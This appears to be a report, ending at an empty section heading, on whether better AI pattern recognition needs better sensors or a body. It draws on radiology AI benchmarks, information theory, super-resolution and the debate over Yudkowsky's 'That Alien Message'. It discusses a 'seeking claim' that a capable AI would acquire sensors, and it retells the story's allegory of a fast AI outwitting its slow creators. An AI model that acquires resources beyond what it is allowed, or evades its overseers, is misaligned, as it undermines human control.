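# Whether a more capable AI would need better sensors and a body to recognise patterns better

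## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A common claim about advanced artificial intelligence is that a computer program can get only so good at recognising patterns in the data people give it, that it would need richer senses and a body to improve further, and that a capable enough program would therefore try to get them. Information theory bears on this claim because it deals with how much information a signal contains. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether thought depends on having a body, and AI researchers can test what programs trained on text and pictures can do. The claim combines several ideas that can be true or false separately, so two people can disagree about it while talking about different parts.

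### A misread X-ray

Suppose a patient moves during a chest X-ray. Someone gives the image to a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) and asks whether it shows pneumonia. The model answers no, but the patient has pneumonia.

The film may be at fault. A sensor is a device or organ that turns a physical state of the world into a signal. Here the sensor is the detector behind the patient's chest, and the signal is a grid of brightness values. When the patient moves, each point of the lung smears across several points of the grid. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a test of AI models on degraded medical images, imitates this with a filter that mixes each pixel with its neighbours along one direction. Fine detail is lost first, and *MedProbCLIP* (2026), discussing blur in general, notes that radiologists depend on it. In *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), one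 score on X-rays fell from 77.86 to 72.14 when the images included patient movement.

A model can also misread an X-ray film that is good enough. Perception is the processing that turns a sensor's signal into a description of objects and events, and it can fail even when the sensor works. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, found that models that write X-ray reports get much worse on poor images. They then reduced this drop in performance by training the model to learn features that hold up across good and bad images, so at least some of the drop came from how the model read the images.

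Reasoning is the step from a description to a conclusion, and it can fail even when perception is correct. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of failure from OpenAI's GPT-5. The model made a perceptual error when it missed a swelling at the lower end of the ureter that radiologists could see clearly. It made a reasoning error on another image, where it correctly identified that the collarbone sat too high but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of an injury to the joint at the collarbone's outer end. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of human radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist missed something visible in retrospect, and 20–40% are errors of interpretation.

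The medical literature does not always separate faults in the image from errors in reading it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* treats technical faults as a separate class that arises before the radiologist's work begins, but *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists poor images and the limits of equipment among the causes of perceptual error. The distinction matters here because only a fault in the signal is a direct reason to buy a better sensor.

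Finally, the model may lack medical experience. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers about brain scans and attributed 51 to reasoning, 27 to perception, 13 to invented findings and only 9 to missing medical knowledge. Their scheme had no category for a bad scan. More medical training would not obviously fix poor perception either. In *CheXpercept*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on chest X-rays, five of them specialised for medicine. The best models could tell whether a lesion was present about 92% of the time. When asked whether an outline drawn around the lesion needed major correction, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The medical models did no better than the general ones, and mostly did worse on the finer questions.

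But "experience" can also mean time spent in the world with patients, which no collection of scans provides. Embodiment means having a physical body whose movements change what the system senses. A radiographer who sees the patient shift, asks him to hold his breath and retakes the image is using a body in this sense. A camera bolted to a wall is a physical object, but it isn't embodied.

Grounding is the link between a system's internal symbols and the things outside it that they stand for. A doctor connects the word "pneumonia" to people who cough and struggle for breath, as well as to pale patches on an X-ray. The model has only the patches and other words to connect it to, and philosophers dispute whether that is enough for the word to mean anything to the model.

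### How the models learn

A large language model is a neural network, a program with often billions of adjustable values. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers run it over enormous amounts of text and check each prediction against the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, its loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then shifts all the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the cycle repeats. Afterwards, people compare the model's answers with one another, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

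A vision-language model usually adds an image encoder, a second network that cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A further step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens. The encoder has often been trained separately beforehand, for instance to match pictures to captions. Engineers then train the combined system on pictures with accompanying text, such as captions or questions with answers. The task is again to predict the text, but the system can now use the picture as well.

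This training rewards correct text, which a model can sometimes produce without much use of the picture. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports this finding, so a right answer about an X-ray is weak evidence that the model perceived anything. The model also learns entirely second-hand, from pictures and captions that other people made, without moving or trying anything itself. Later training can differ in this respect, since developers also let models practise on tasks where they run code or use software tools and get the results back.

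### Recognising more from the same data, or by getting other data

Pattern recognition means inferring a hidden variable Y, such as a class, a cause or a future value, from a signal X. In a chest image, for example, X is the grid of brightness values and Y is whether the patient has pneumonia. A recogniser is a rule f that turns X into a guess about Y, and its accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y.

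Being "better at recognising patterns" can mean two things. Same-input superiority means recognising more than a rival does from identical data, so f beats g on the same X. By definition it needs no better sensor, because a better sensor would change X. Same-target superiority means recognising the same thing better than a rival when each may gather whatever data it likes. One side may work from X and the other from X′, which could be a repeat X-ray, a CT scan or a blood test. This kind of superiority may well need a better sensor, because every signal limits how much any f can extract from it, and the limit is higher for a rival with a CT scanner.

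The test that Datta and colleagues built is a fairly clean measure of same-input superiority. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models looked at the same 50 images, all chosen because the image alone was enough for the diagnosis. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Better scanners could not have been what the models lacked. Within about three months Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had passed the trainees, as the project announced in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The improvement came from a different model, with no change in the sensors. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers a larger second version, with 200 cases and 16 models. The strongest models came close to the radiologists by raw hit rate, but the radiologists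 still led by 988.7 points to 758, out of a possible 2,000, on the main score, which penalises confident mistakes.

The phrase "identical data", though, covers only the data the two readers are given, not their earlier experience or training. The radiologist has worked for years in a clinic and lived a lifetime in a body, and Gemini 3.0 Pro may have trained on more or better medical images than GPT-5 did. Same-input superiority requires no better sensor at the moment of reading, but the reader must have acquired the skill earlier, and one can still argue that acquiring it requires a body.

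### Four claims, and what "need" means

The popular claim contains at least four:

- The sensor claim: better recognition needs better sensors.
- The body claim: better recognition needs learning through a body.
- The action claim: better recognition needs interventions. An intervention is setting a variable from outside to see what follows, as opposed to watching it vary. Giving half of a group of patients an antibiotic and comparing their later X-rays is an intervention; comparing patients who happened to take it with patients who did not is observation.
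- The seeking claim: a capable AI would try to get these things.

None of these follows from another. Software that searches telescope images finds fainter galaxies when the telescope gets a bigger mirror, but a body would not help it. A robot that had spent years handling objects might interpret old photographs better than a system without that experience, even with no improvement in its cameras. Action does not require a body either, since a program intervenes when it changes one line of code, runs the code and compares the output.

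Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, hold a mixed view of this kind. They define embodiment more loosely, as spatial presence in the physical world, and argue that intelligence does not require it. They think an agent has to act and get feedback to understand causes, but that it can do so in an entirely digital environment. In this report's terms, they reject the body claim and accept something close to the action claim.

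The seeking claim depends on an agent's goals in a way the others do not. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by its own goals if it learns something before it decides. If a doctor's only goal is to choose a treatment, a repeat X-ray that could not change that choice has no value, however sharp the picture. A model that only labels the image in front of it may fit the sensor claim perfectly and still never look for a better camera. An agent may also seek sensors because it mistakenly believes they will help.

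The claim that better sensors help and the claim that a body helps are independent, but they can be hard to test separately, because a body usually brings extra sensors as well as the ability to intervene. If a robot learns something that a model trained on video does not, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether the sensors or the ability to intervene made the difference.

"Need" can mean that recognition is impossible without better sensors or a body, that it takes more time or resources without them, or merely that they help. Suppose the target is a small tumour deep in the lung. No analysis of an ordinary photograph of the patient's chest will reveal it. A reader who has trained on a great many blurred X-rays might find it on a blurred X-ray. If the tumour is already obvious on an average X-ray, a sharper one makes the diagnosis slightly easier.

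Writers slide between these readings. *The Need For a Body*, an essay on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, opens with the view that AI "will probably require a body", because otherwise it would not understand basic ideas such as cause and effect. It ends with the weaker claim that a body helps, because AI systems with bodies will do more of what people want. The essay also mentions an argument that a body might be necessary to create a mind but not to run one afterwards, so anyone claiming that AI needs a body should specify when. Ma and Narayanan deny that a body is indispensable, but they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build. On the middle reading, where doing without a body is possible but difficult, the two works are closer than their titles suggest.

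Each of the four claims therefore has to be considered under all three readings of "need". The seeking claim does not use the word, but the readings still matter to it because an agent has a strong reason to seek something it cannot achieve its goals without, and a much weaker reason to seek a convenience it can replace with more computation.

### Turing's choice between chess and sense organs

Alan Turing (1950) gave an early statement of the dispute at the end of the paper that introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and asked where to begin. He wrote that many people would start with something very abstract, like chess. The alternative was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and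 naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Turing had proposed a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, which a large computer would control from a distance. In his later 1950 paper, however, Turing was not much worried that a machine being taught might have no legs and possibly no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, and argued that her education showed teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller did have touch and a body that moved, so her example counts against a strict need for eyes and ears but does not show whether a body is needed.

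Machines have since succeeded at both of Turing's starting points, chess and English. Programs reached superhuman strength at chess without sense organs. Turing had paired English with sense organs, but large language models learned it mostly from text. Ma and Narayanan take this as proof that predicting language does not require grounding. It is less clear what this shows about the need for a body, because the people who wrote the text had eyes and hands, and much of what they wrote was about what they had seen and done with them.

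## What a sensor limits, and what better processing can recover

The sensor claim is false when stated loosely, because a better model can get more out of the same X-ray. More precisely, a given signal X sets a ceiling on how accurately any rule f can guess Y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A recogniser that has reached this ceiling can improve only with a different signal, while one below it can also improve through better processing. This version of the claim is a mathematical fact, and the practical dispute is about how close a given recogniser is to the ceiling.

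### Processing adds no information

Before the X-ray, the doctor is uncertain about Y, whether the patient has pneumonia. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. If pneumonia is as likely as not, the entropy is 1 bit. If only one patient in ten has it, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because "no" is already a good guess. Mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much the signal X reduces this uncertainty on average, where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains after seeing X.

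Suppose a program computes something new, Z, from X alone. Z might be a sharpened image, a list of features or a written report. The data processing inequality is the rule that I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), so Z never contains more information about the patient's condition than the original image did. The proof is short. The information that X and Z together carry about Y splits up in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

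The term I(Y;Z|X) is zero because Z is computed from X and adds no information about the patient beyond what X contains. The term I(Y;X|Z) cannot be negative, so I(Y;Z) is at most I(Y;X). This holds even if the computation uses random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to the patient. The rule also applies inside a simple neural network, where each layer uses only the previous layer's output, so the last layer contains no more information about the patient than the pixels did.

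An experienced radiologist gets more from a blurred film than a student does because her experience with films in general improves the rule f that she applies, so she wastes less of the information in X. That experience contains nothing specific to the patient in front of her, so the limit I(Y;X) stays the same. If she also looks at the patient's X-ray from last month, W, the limit becomes I(Y;X,W), which can be larger. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, develops an idea of the information theorist Thomas Cover, who compared data processing inequalities to the second law of thermodynamics, but for systems that evolve without an external memory. Buscemi also proved the converse, that if the inequalities hold, the system has no such memory. In the X-ray case, the relevant memory would be one that holds information about this patient.

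### The lowest achievable error

Let η(x) be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, given the film x. The best possible rule picks the likelier answer, so it is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. Averaging this error probability over all films gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any recogniser can achieve with that signal. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, with two classes, the best classifier for a processed signal is never more accurate than the best classifier for the raw one.

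Suppose a sensor returns a single number, which averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for patients with pneumonia, and the two groups are equally common. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 2 shifts each reading. The best rule is to answer "pneumonia" whenever the reading is above 0. This is wrong only when noise pushes the reading across 0, which is half a standard deviation from either mean. The probability of being right is therefore Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 instead, 0 is a full standard deviation from either mean, and the best accuracy rises to Φ(1) = 84.1%. The noisier sensor supplies about 0.16 of the 1 bit needed to settle the diagnosis, and the better one about 0.49.

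Suppose a recogniser scores 60% with the poor sensor. Of its 40 errors in every 100 cases, 30.9 are unavoidable with that signal and 9.1 come from poor processing. A more intelligent system could gain at most those 9.1 points. It might score 75% over a short run by luck, but if it kept doing so, either it must be getting information from somewhere else or the description of the noise must be wrong. Replacing the sensor raises the maximum accuracy by 15 points, though whether that is worth the price depends on what the extra accuracy is for.

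Prior knowledge can also raise accuracy in this example without any change to the sensor. If nine in ten patients are healthy, the best rule is to answer "pneumonia" only at a much higher reading, which gives an accuracy of 90.1%. But always answering "healthy" without looking at the sensor would give 90%, so high accuracy alone does not show that a sensor is good.

### Why cleaning up a signal can still help

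Engineers often clean up an image before classifying it, and this often works even though, by the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the class. Turgeman and Tirer explain why with a classifier that learns the average example of each class and assigns a new case to the nearer average. It would become the best possible classifier with unlimited training examples, but with any finite number its estimated averages are slightly off in every dimension of the data. Dropping dimensions irrelevant to the class removes part of this error without losing any useful signal. By their formula, for data with 2,000 dimensions, 1,000 training examples per class and one of the noise levels they simulated, dropping half the dimensions cuts the classifier's error rate from 32.6% to 29.3%. The Bayes error, the lowest rate any classifier could achieve, is 22.7% in that case, so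 the processing closes about a third of the gap. They found a similar pattern when they trained neural networks on noisy photographs, where the benefit of denoising rose at first and then fell as the training set grew.

Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, found the same in simulated breast scans. They trained networks to detect clusters of tiny calcium deposits in blurred scans, with and without super-resolution, which is processing that tries to recover fine detail from a coarse image. Networks trained on 20,000 images or fewer did better with the sharpened scans, but those trained on 50,000 or more did no better than with the blurred ones. On another task, telling two nearby points from a short line, images that had been sharp from the start gave much better results than those sharpened by software.

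Removing noise from an image can also make faint details harder to detect. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) tests networks that denoise low-dose CT scans. With artificial lesions inserted at one fixed contrast, a standard mathematical model of a human reader detected them less well after denoising in all 27 training runs. An image that looks better to a person, or scores better pixel by pixel, may have lost faint marks needed for diagnosis.

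Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The product of two large prime numbers contains full information about both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to extract them with an ordinary computer. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define the information that a given limited observer can use. Computation can increase this usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the idea to physics, where processing the data can reveal structure that was already there but that an observer could not detect. A more capable AI is a less limited observer, so it can use more of the information in X, up to the limit set by Shannon's theory, which is the same for every observer.

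### When more sensors stop helping

Instead of buying the better sensor in the example, a hospital could average several readings from the poor one. Averaging doesn't change the class means, but it partly cancels noise that is independent between readings. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 2/√n. For four readings this is 1, so accuracy reaches 84.1%, the same as with the better sensor. Sixteen readings would reach 97.7%.

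This requires the hospital to keep the numbers themselves. If it instead turns each reading into a yes or no and takes a majority vote of the four, breaking ties with a coin toss, the best accuracy it can reach is only 77.3%. Reducing a reading to a yes or no loses no accuracy when there is only one reading, but it discards how strong the evidence was, which would help when combining several.

Readings often share some of their noise. If a patient moves while several detectors are recording, all of their images blur together. When every pair of readings has noise with correlation ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading, the variance of their average is

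σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and four readings, the variance is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the best accuracy is 73.6%. Going from one reading to four adds 4.5 percentage points, but all further readings together can add at most 2.4 more. As the number of readings grows without limit, the variance falls only to 2 and the accuracy rises to 76.0%, so a single sensor with a noise variance below 2 is more accurate than any number of these sensors combined.

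Something similar seems to happen in brains. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes an old puzzle about why single neurons sometimes detect a weak stimulus as well as the whole animal does, although the animal could average over many of them. One explanation is that neurons share noise, which averaging can't remove. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that were watching a moving pattern. Information about the direction of movement grew more slowly than the number of neurons. The researchers predict that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of this information, far fewer than that brain area contains. This extrapolates well beyond the number of neurons they recorded, but it is consistent with shared noise limiting what averaging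 can gain.

Shared noise is not always harmful. According to *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a paper on the brain's hippocampus, correlated noise can cap the information only if part of it changes the readings in the same way as a real change in the stimulus would. A recogniser can subtract noise that does not do this, much as noise-cancelling headphones do using a microphone. If the hospital adds a second sensor that does not respond to pneumonia and records only noise, with the same standard deviation as the noise in the first, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, subtracting the predictable part of the noise raises the best accuracy from 69.1% to 71.8%. With a correlation of 0.9, the accuracy rises to 87.4%, which is more than any number of the original sensors could reach with noise correlated at 0.5. So when adding more of the same sensors no longer improves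 an AI's results, a different kind of sensor might, even if it cannot detect the target.

### Which shortcomings computation can repair

A sensor can fall short in at least five ways. The first is noise, which computation can reduce, within the limits above, by averaging repeated readings or subtracting the noise it can predict. The second is coarse resolution, which merges nearby points into one. Computation can sometimes separate them again if it can rely on strong assumptions about the scene.

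The sensor's range may be too narrow. A camera pixel that has reached its maximum gives the same value for a bright lamp and the sun, and no calculation on that pixel can tell them apart. Neighbouring pixels or a second, darker exposure may help. The sensor may also record the wrong physical quantity, as an ordinary photograph does when the target is a tumour deep in the lung. Processing can then detect the target only if it left some indirect trace in what the sensor recorded. The sensor may also have recorded at the wrong moment. An X-ray from Monday cannot show fluid that entered the lung on Wednesday. A model can predict a later state from an earlier one when the process between them is regular, so it can predict a planet's position much better than an accident.

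### Super-resolution and compressed sensing

A microscope or telescope removes all detail finer than a certain cut-off. Mathematically, any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and the instrument removes the patterns above a frequency f_c. The finest detail it resolves directly is about 1/f_c wide.

Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, showed that computation can sometimes recover detail that a sensor has blurred. They considered scenes made of separate points, like idealised stars, whose positions and brightnesses are unknown. Of the many scenes that would fit the blurred data, their method picks the one with the smallest total brightness, counting negative values as positive. In one dimension, this recovers every position exactly if there is no noise and the points are at least 2/f_c apart, where f_c is the highest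 spatial frequency the sensor captures. The number of points need not be known in advance. For two-dimensional scenes, their proof requires a separation of at least 2.38/f_c.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Without a minimum distance between points, the problem is, in their words, "hopelessly ill posed", because a tight cluster of points can vanish almost completely from the blurred data. Fernandez-Granda (2015), in *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming*, later lowered the one-dimensional requirement to 1.26/f_c. It cannot go much lower, because below 1/f_c two different scenes can give practically the same data. Noise also limits recovery. The guaranteed bound on the error grows with the noise level times the square of the super-resolution factor, the ratio of the desired resolution to that of the data. Asking for detail five times finer multiplies the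 bound by 25, and ten times finer by 100.

Compressed sensing is a related method that fills in missing measurements. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, started from a standard test image for medical scanners, made of a few smooth ellipses. They kept only the frequencies along 22 lines through the centre of the frequency plane. Between the lines, the sampling was almost 50 times sparser than the usual rule for exact recovery requires. The standard reconstruction, which sets the missing frequencies to zero, was full of streaks. When they instead chose, from all the images that fitted the data, the one with the least total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, they got an exact copy of the original.

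This works because the image is sparse. Its brightness changes only at the edges of the ellipses, so a few numbers describe it. In their experiments with signals made of isolated spikes, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time when there was at most one spike for every eight measurements. The choice of measurements matters too. A signal with 10,000 positions and a spike at every hundredth one has nonzero frequency components only at multiples of 100. A sensor that recorded only the other 9,900 frequencies would return all zeros, the same as for an empty signal. Candes and colleagues give a general version of this counterexample, and their main theorem avoids it by assuming that the measured frequencies are chosen at random, which makes such a coincidence very unlikely.

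Neither method breaks the data processing inequality. No two scenes that satisfy the assumptions give the same data, so the signal already contained the information that the computation made visible. If the assumptions are false, the same computation can return a sharp picture of something that is not there.

Neural networks learn their assumptions from examples, and the same limit applies to them. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show that if two realistic images could have produced the same measurement and differ by a distance D, any reconstruction is at least D/2 away from one of them, whatever method produced it. They then looked for such pairs in brain MRI with an eightfold reduction in measurements. They added a cyst to a scan in a way that left almost no trace in the measurements. The network they tested gave almost the same reconstruction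 with and without the cyst, so a real cyst of that kind would have been missing from the image. A larger mass did leave a clear trace in the measurements.

They found both cases again in satellite images that software enlarges fourfold, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. No method could tell from one coarse image whether certain buildings were in good condition. But when they tried to remove a group of houses from the enlarged image while keeping it consistent with the coarse one, they could only blur the houses, so a viewer can trust that something like houses stood there. How much a better algorithm can recover therefore varies between details of the same image, and for some details the data fit several hypotheses that no intelligence could tell apart.

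### Estimating a ceiling that nobody can see

In the two-class example, the noise distribution is known exactly. For real X-rays nobody knows η(x), so the ceiling can only be estimated. An estimate can still help in deciding whether an AI needs a better sensor, but it can be badly wrong.

The best recogniser so far provides the simplest evidence of a sensor's limit, because the Bayes error cannot be higher than that recogniser's true error rate. Radiologists far outscored GPT-5 on the same images, which showed that most of its errors were not caused by limits in the images. But even if nobody beats the record for ten years, that does not prove the sensor has reached its limit, because everyone may have missed the same pattern.

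Another approach uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, its error is at most twice the Bayes error, so an error of 40% would mean that the Bayes error is at least 20%. But images have so many dimensions that a close match is hard to find even in a large collection. Among more than 16,500 brain scans, Iagaru and colleagues found no two close enough to count as explanations of the same measurement, so they had to construct their pairs by editing scans. Where engineers understand the sensor well, they can simulate it and train a very large network on the simulated data until more data and more layers stop helping, as Zhang and colleagues did, though the result is only as accurate as the simulation.

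In a newer method, many people label each image. If 40 of 50 readers see pneumonia and 10 do not, the estimated η is 0.8 and the image contributes an error of 0.2. Averaging these errors over all images gives an estimate of the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, studied how far off this estimate can be. For 10,000 small photographs in two classes, with about 50 labels each, earlier theory put the upper bound on the estimate's average error at 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error itself cannot exceed 0.5. They lowered this bound to 0.00276. But the best model they cite for these photographs has an error rate of 0.0005, so even the new bound is too loose to show whether that model can be improved.

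The guarantee also assumes that the labels reflect the true probabilities, and in this case they did not. The estimated "lowest achievable" error was higher than the error the model had actually achieved. Ushio and colleagues point to how the labels were made. The original labels effectively date from before the photographs were shrunk, while the 50 people who labelled each image saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. Statistical correction can help, but it is not enough for the probabilities to be right on average. If two classes are equally common, a labeller who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated in that sense, and the method would then put the Bayes error at 50% for any sensor. The correction Ushio and colleagues recommend works if the labels at least rank the images correctly, from least to most likely to belong to the class. People may fail to do even that when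 they cannot see the pattern, and in those cases an AI better than people would have the most to gain without a new sensor.

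## How much physics could be inferred from a few video frames

An AI could read X-rays better than any person and still extract far less than the images allow. People have argued at length about a more extreme case of what reasoning alone could achieve: whether a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than any human, could work out the laws of physics from a few frames of ordinary video. Here the signal X is the video and the hidden variable Y is the set of laws governing the scene. If it could, a cheap webcam is a good enough sensor for fundamental physics, and the sensor claim is much weaker.

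### A message in the stars

The argument goes back to *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. One day stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People record each change as a bit, 1 for brighter and 0 for dimmer. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, as it would if each group were a cell in a picture 512 cells wide. The flickering stops after 256 rows. The complete frame contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes about seven weeks to arrive.

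Scientists then have ten years to study this one frame, and two theories survive. In one, the frame is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it shows a cellular automaton, a grid where each cell's next state follows from its neighbours' states by a fixed rule. When a second frame arrives, its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theory and fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects. The third frame shows how the movements change over time and forces a major revision of the equations. By the fifth, new frames look almost exactly as predicted. The humans turn out to be living in a simulation on the alien senders' computer, where time runs much faster than in the aliens' world, and they eventually outwit the aliens. The humans in the story represent an AI, while the slow, rather unintelligent aliens represent us.

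Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. (General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time.) The theory might still rank below Newton's mechanics, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

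The story supports this less than it seems to, because its scientists already have telescopes, mathematics and the physics of their own world when the first bit arrives. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians can invent the necessary ideas without seeing examples, as Bernhard Riemann invented curved geometries before Einstein used them.

A contest on the forum LessWrong posed a small version of the decoding task. The organiser published an unlabelled file as an "alien message" and gave participants two weeks to explain it. According to *alien message contest solution*, they needed two days. But the file had a compact explanation, because a short program had generated it by repeatedly rewriting a list using a variant of a simple rule. By contrast, a webcam image also depends on the lens, the lighting and everything in the room.

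### The limit on what a bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can support only so much inference. He says an observer cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, either result eliminates half. If the observer gave a 1 only a 1% chance, seeing a 1 eliminates 99% of the probability and seeing a 0 eliminates 1%, so the expected reduction is about 2%. At best, then, 4,194,304 bits could pick out one of 2^4,194,304 equally likely hypotheses, which is far more than the number of physics theories ever proposed.

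To illustrate the upper limit, he uses Solomonoff induction, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's method for learning from data with unlimited computing power. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations start with more. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them, and the remaining programs predict the next bit by weighted vote. No real machine can run this, because some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. Considering only short programs makes the task finite but hardly easier, since there are about 10^150 strings of 500 bits and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

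Solomonoff induction sets an upper limit on what can be inferred from data, but gives little indication of how close a physically possible machine could come to it. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that not even a superintelligence will come close. He lists two further limits: a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Much of the later criticism is in effect that these two limits apply to video of a falling apple.

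### Why more frames add so little

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the apple passage. Titotal assumes that the AI can decode the image file and that mathematics is no obstacle to it. The first image rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second image, points near its centre have shifted more than points near its edge, and some patterns have vanished on one side while others have appeared on the opposite side. From this the AI could guess that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. A third image allows it to notice acceleration.

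Once twenty frames have established that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, another frame adds very little. It makes the estimate of the rate slightly more precise, but that doesn't help choose between theories in which the rate is an adjustable number. Higher resolution doesn't solve this either. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera would. The number of bits in a video is therefore a poor guide to how much physics it contains.

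### The pull between two apples

Under Newton's law of gravity, any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. To see this law at work, rather than just see things fall, the AI would have to notice the apples pulling on each other. titotal calculates this pull for two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but mistakenly gives about the same number for the force and the acceleration. The force is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.25, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing it by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², a number ten times larger. The error carries through to the post's other figures.

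| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Movement of each apple in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | 1.2 days |

The conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If a webcam's picture is a metre wide and 1,920 pixels across, one pixel covers about half a millimetre, which is roughly 400,000 times the distance each apple moves sideways in ten seconds. Three frames at 30 per second cover a fifteenth of a second. In that time the apples fall 2.2 centimetres, which the webcam would show clearly, and each moves sideways by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

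By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational force between the apples. Averaging over an enormous number of videos might not help, because the videos may share the same noise. Two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, possibly in a way that pushes them together every time.

titotal goes further and argues that two apples falling side by side, with no visible attraction, are evidence against Newton's theory for an observer who has never heard of the Earth. That seems too strong. An observer who does not know G learns only that it isn't enormous. With the webcam above, a pull would have to be several billion times stronger than the real one before it moved an apple by a single pixel in three frames. The video is nearly silent about whether apples attract each other, and an observer who believed beforehand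 that they do could go on believing it.

Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in the laboratory in the 1790s using balls of about 160 kg, each of which pulls 1,600 times as hard as a 0.1 kg apple at the same distance. He hung a rod from a thin wire so that a tiny force would turn it, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Ordinary webcam footage would not show anything like this. titotal concludes that an AI could derive the same laws from the same experiments much faster than people did, but would still need the experiments. The AI might not have to carry them out itself, since it could learn a lot from Cavendish's notebook.

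### Theories that predict the same video

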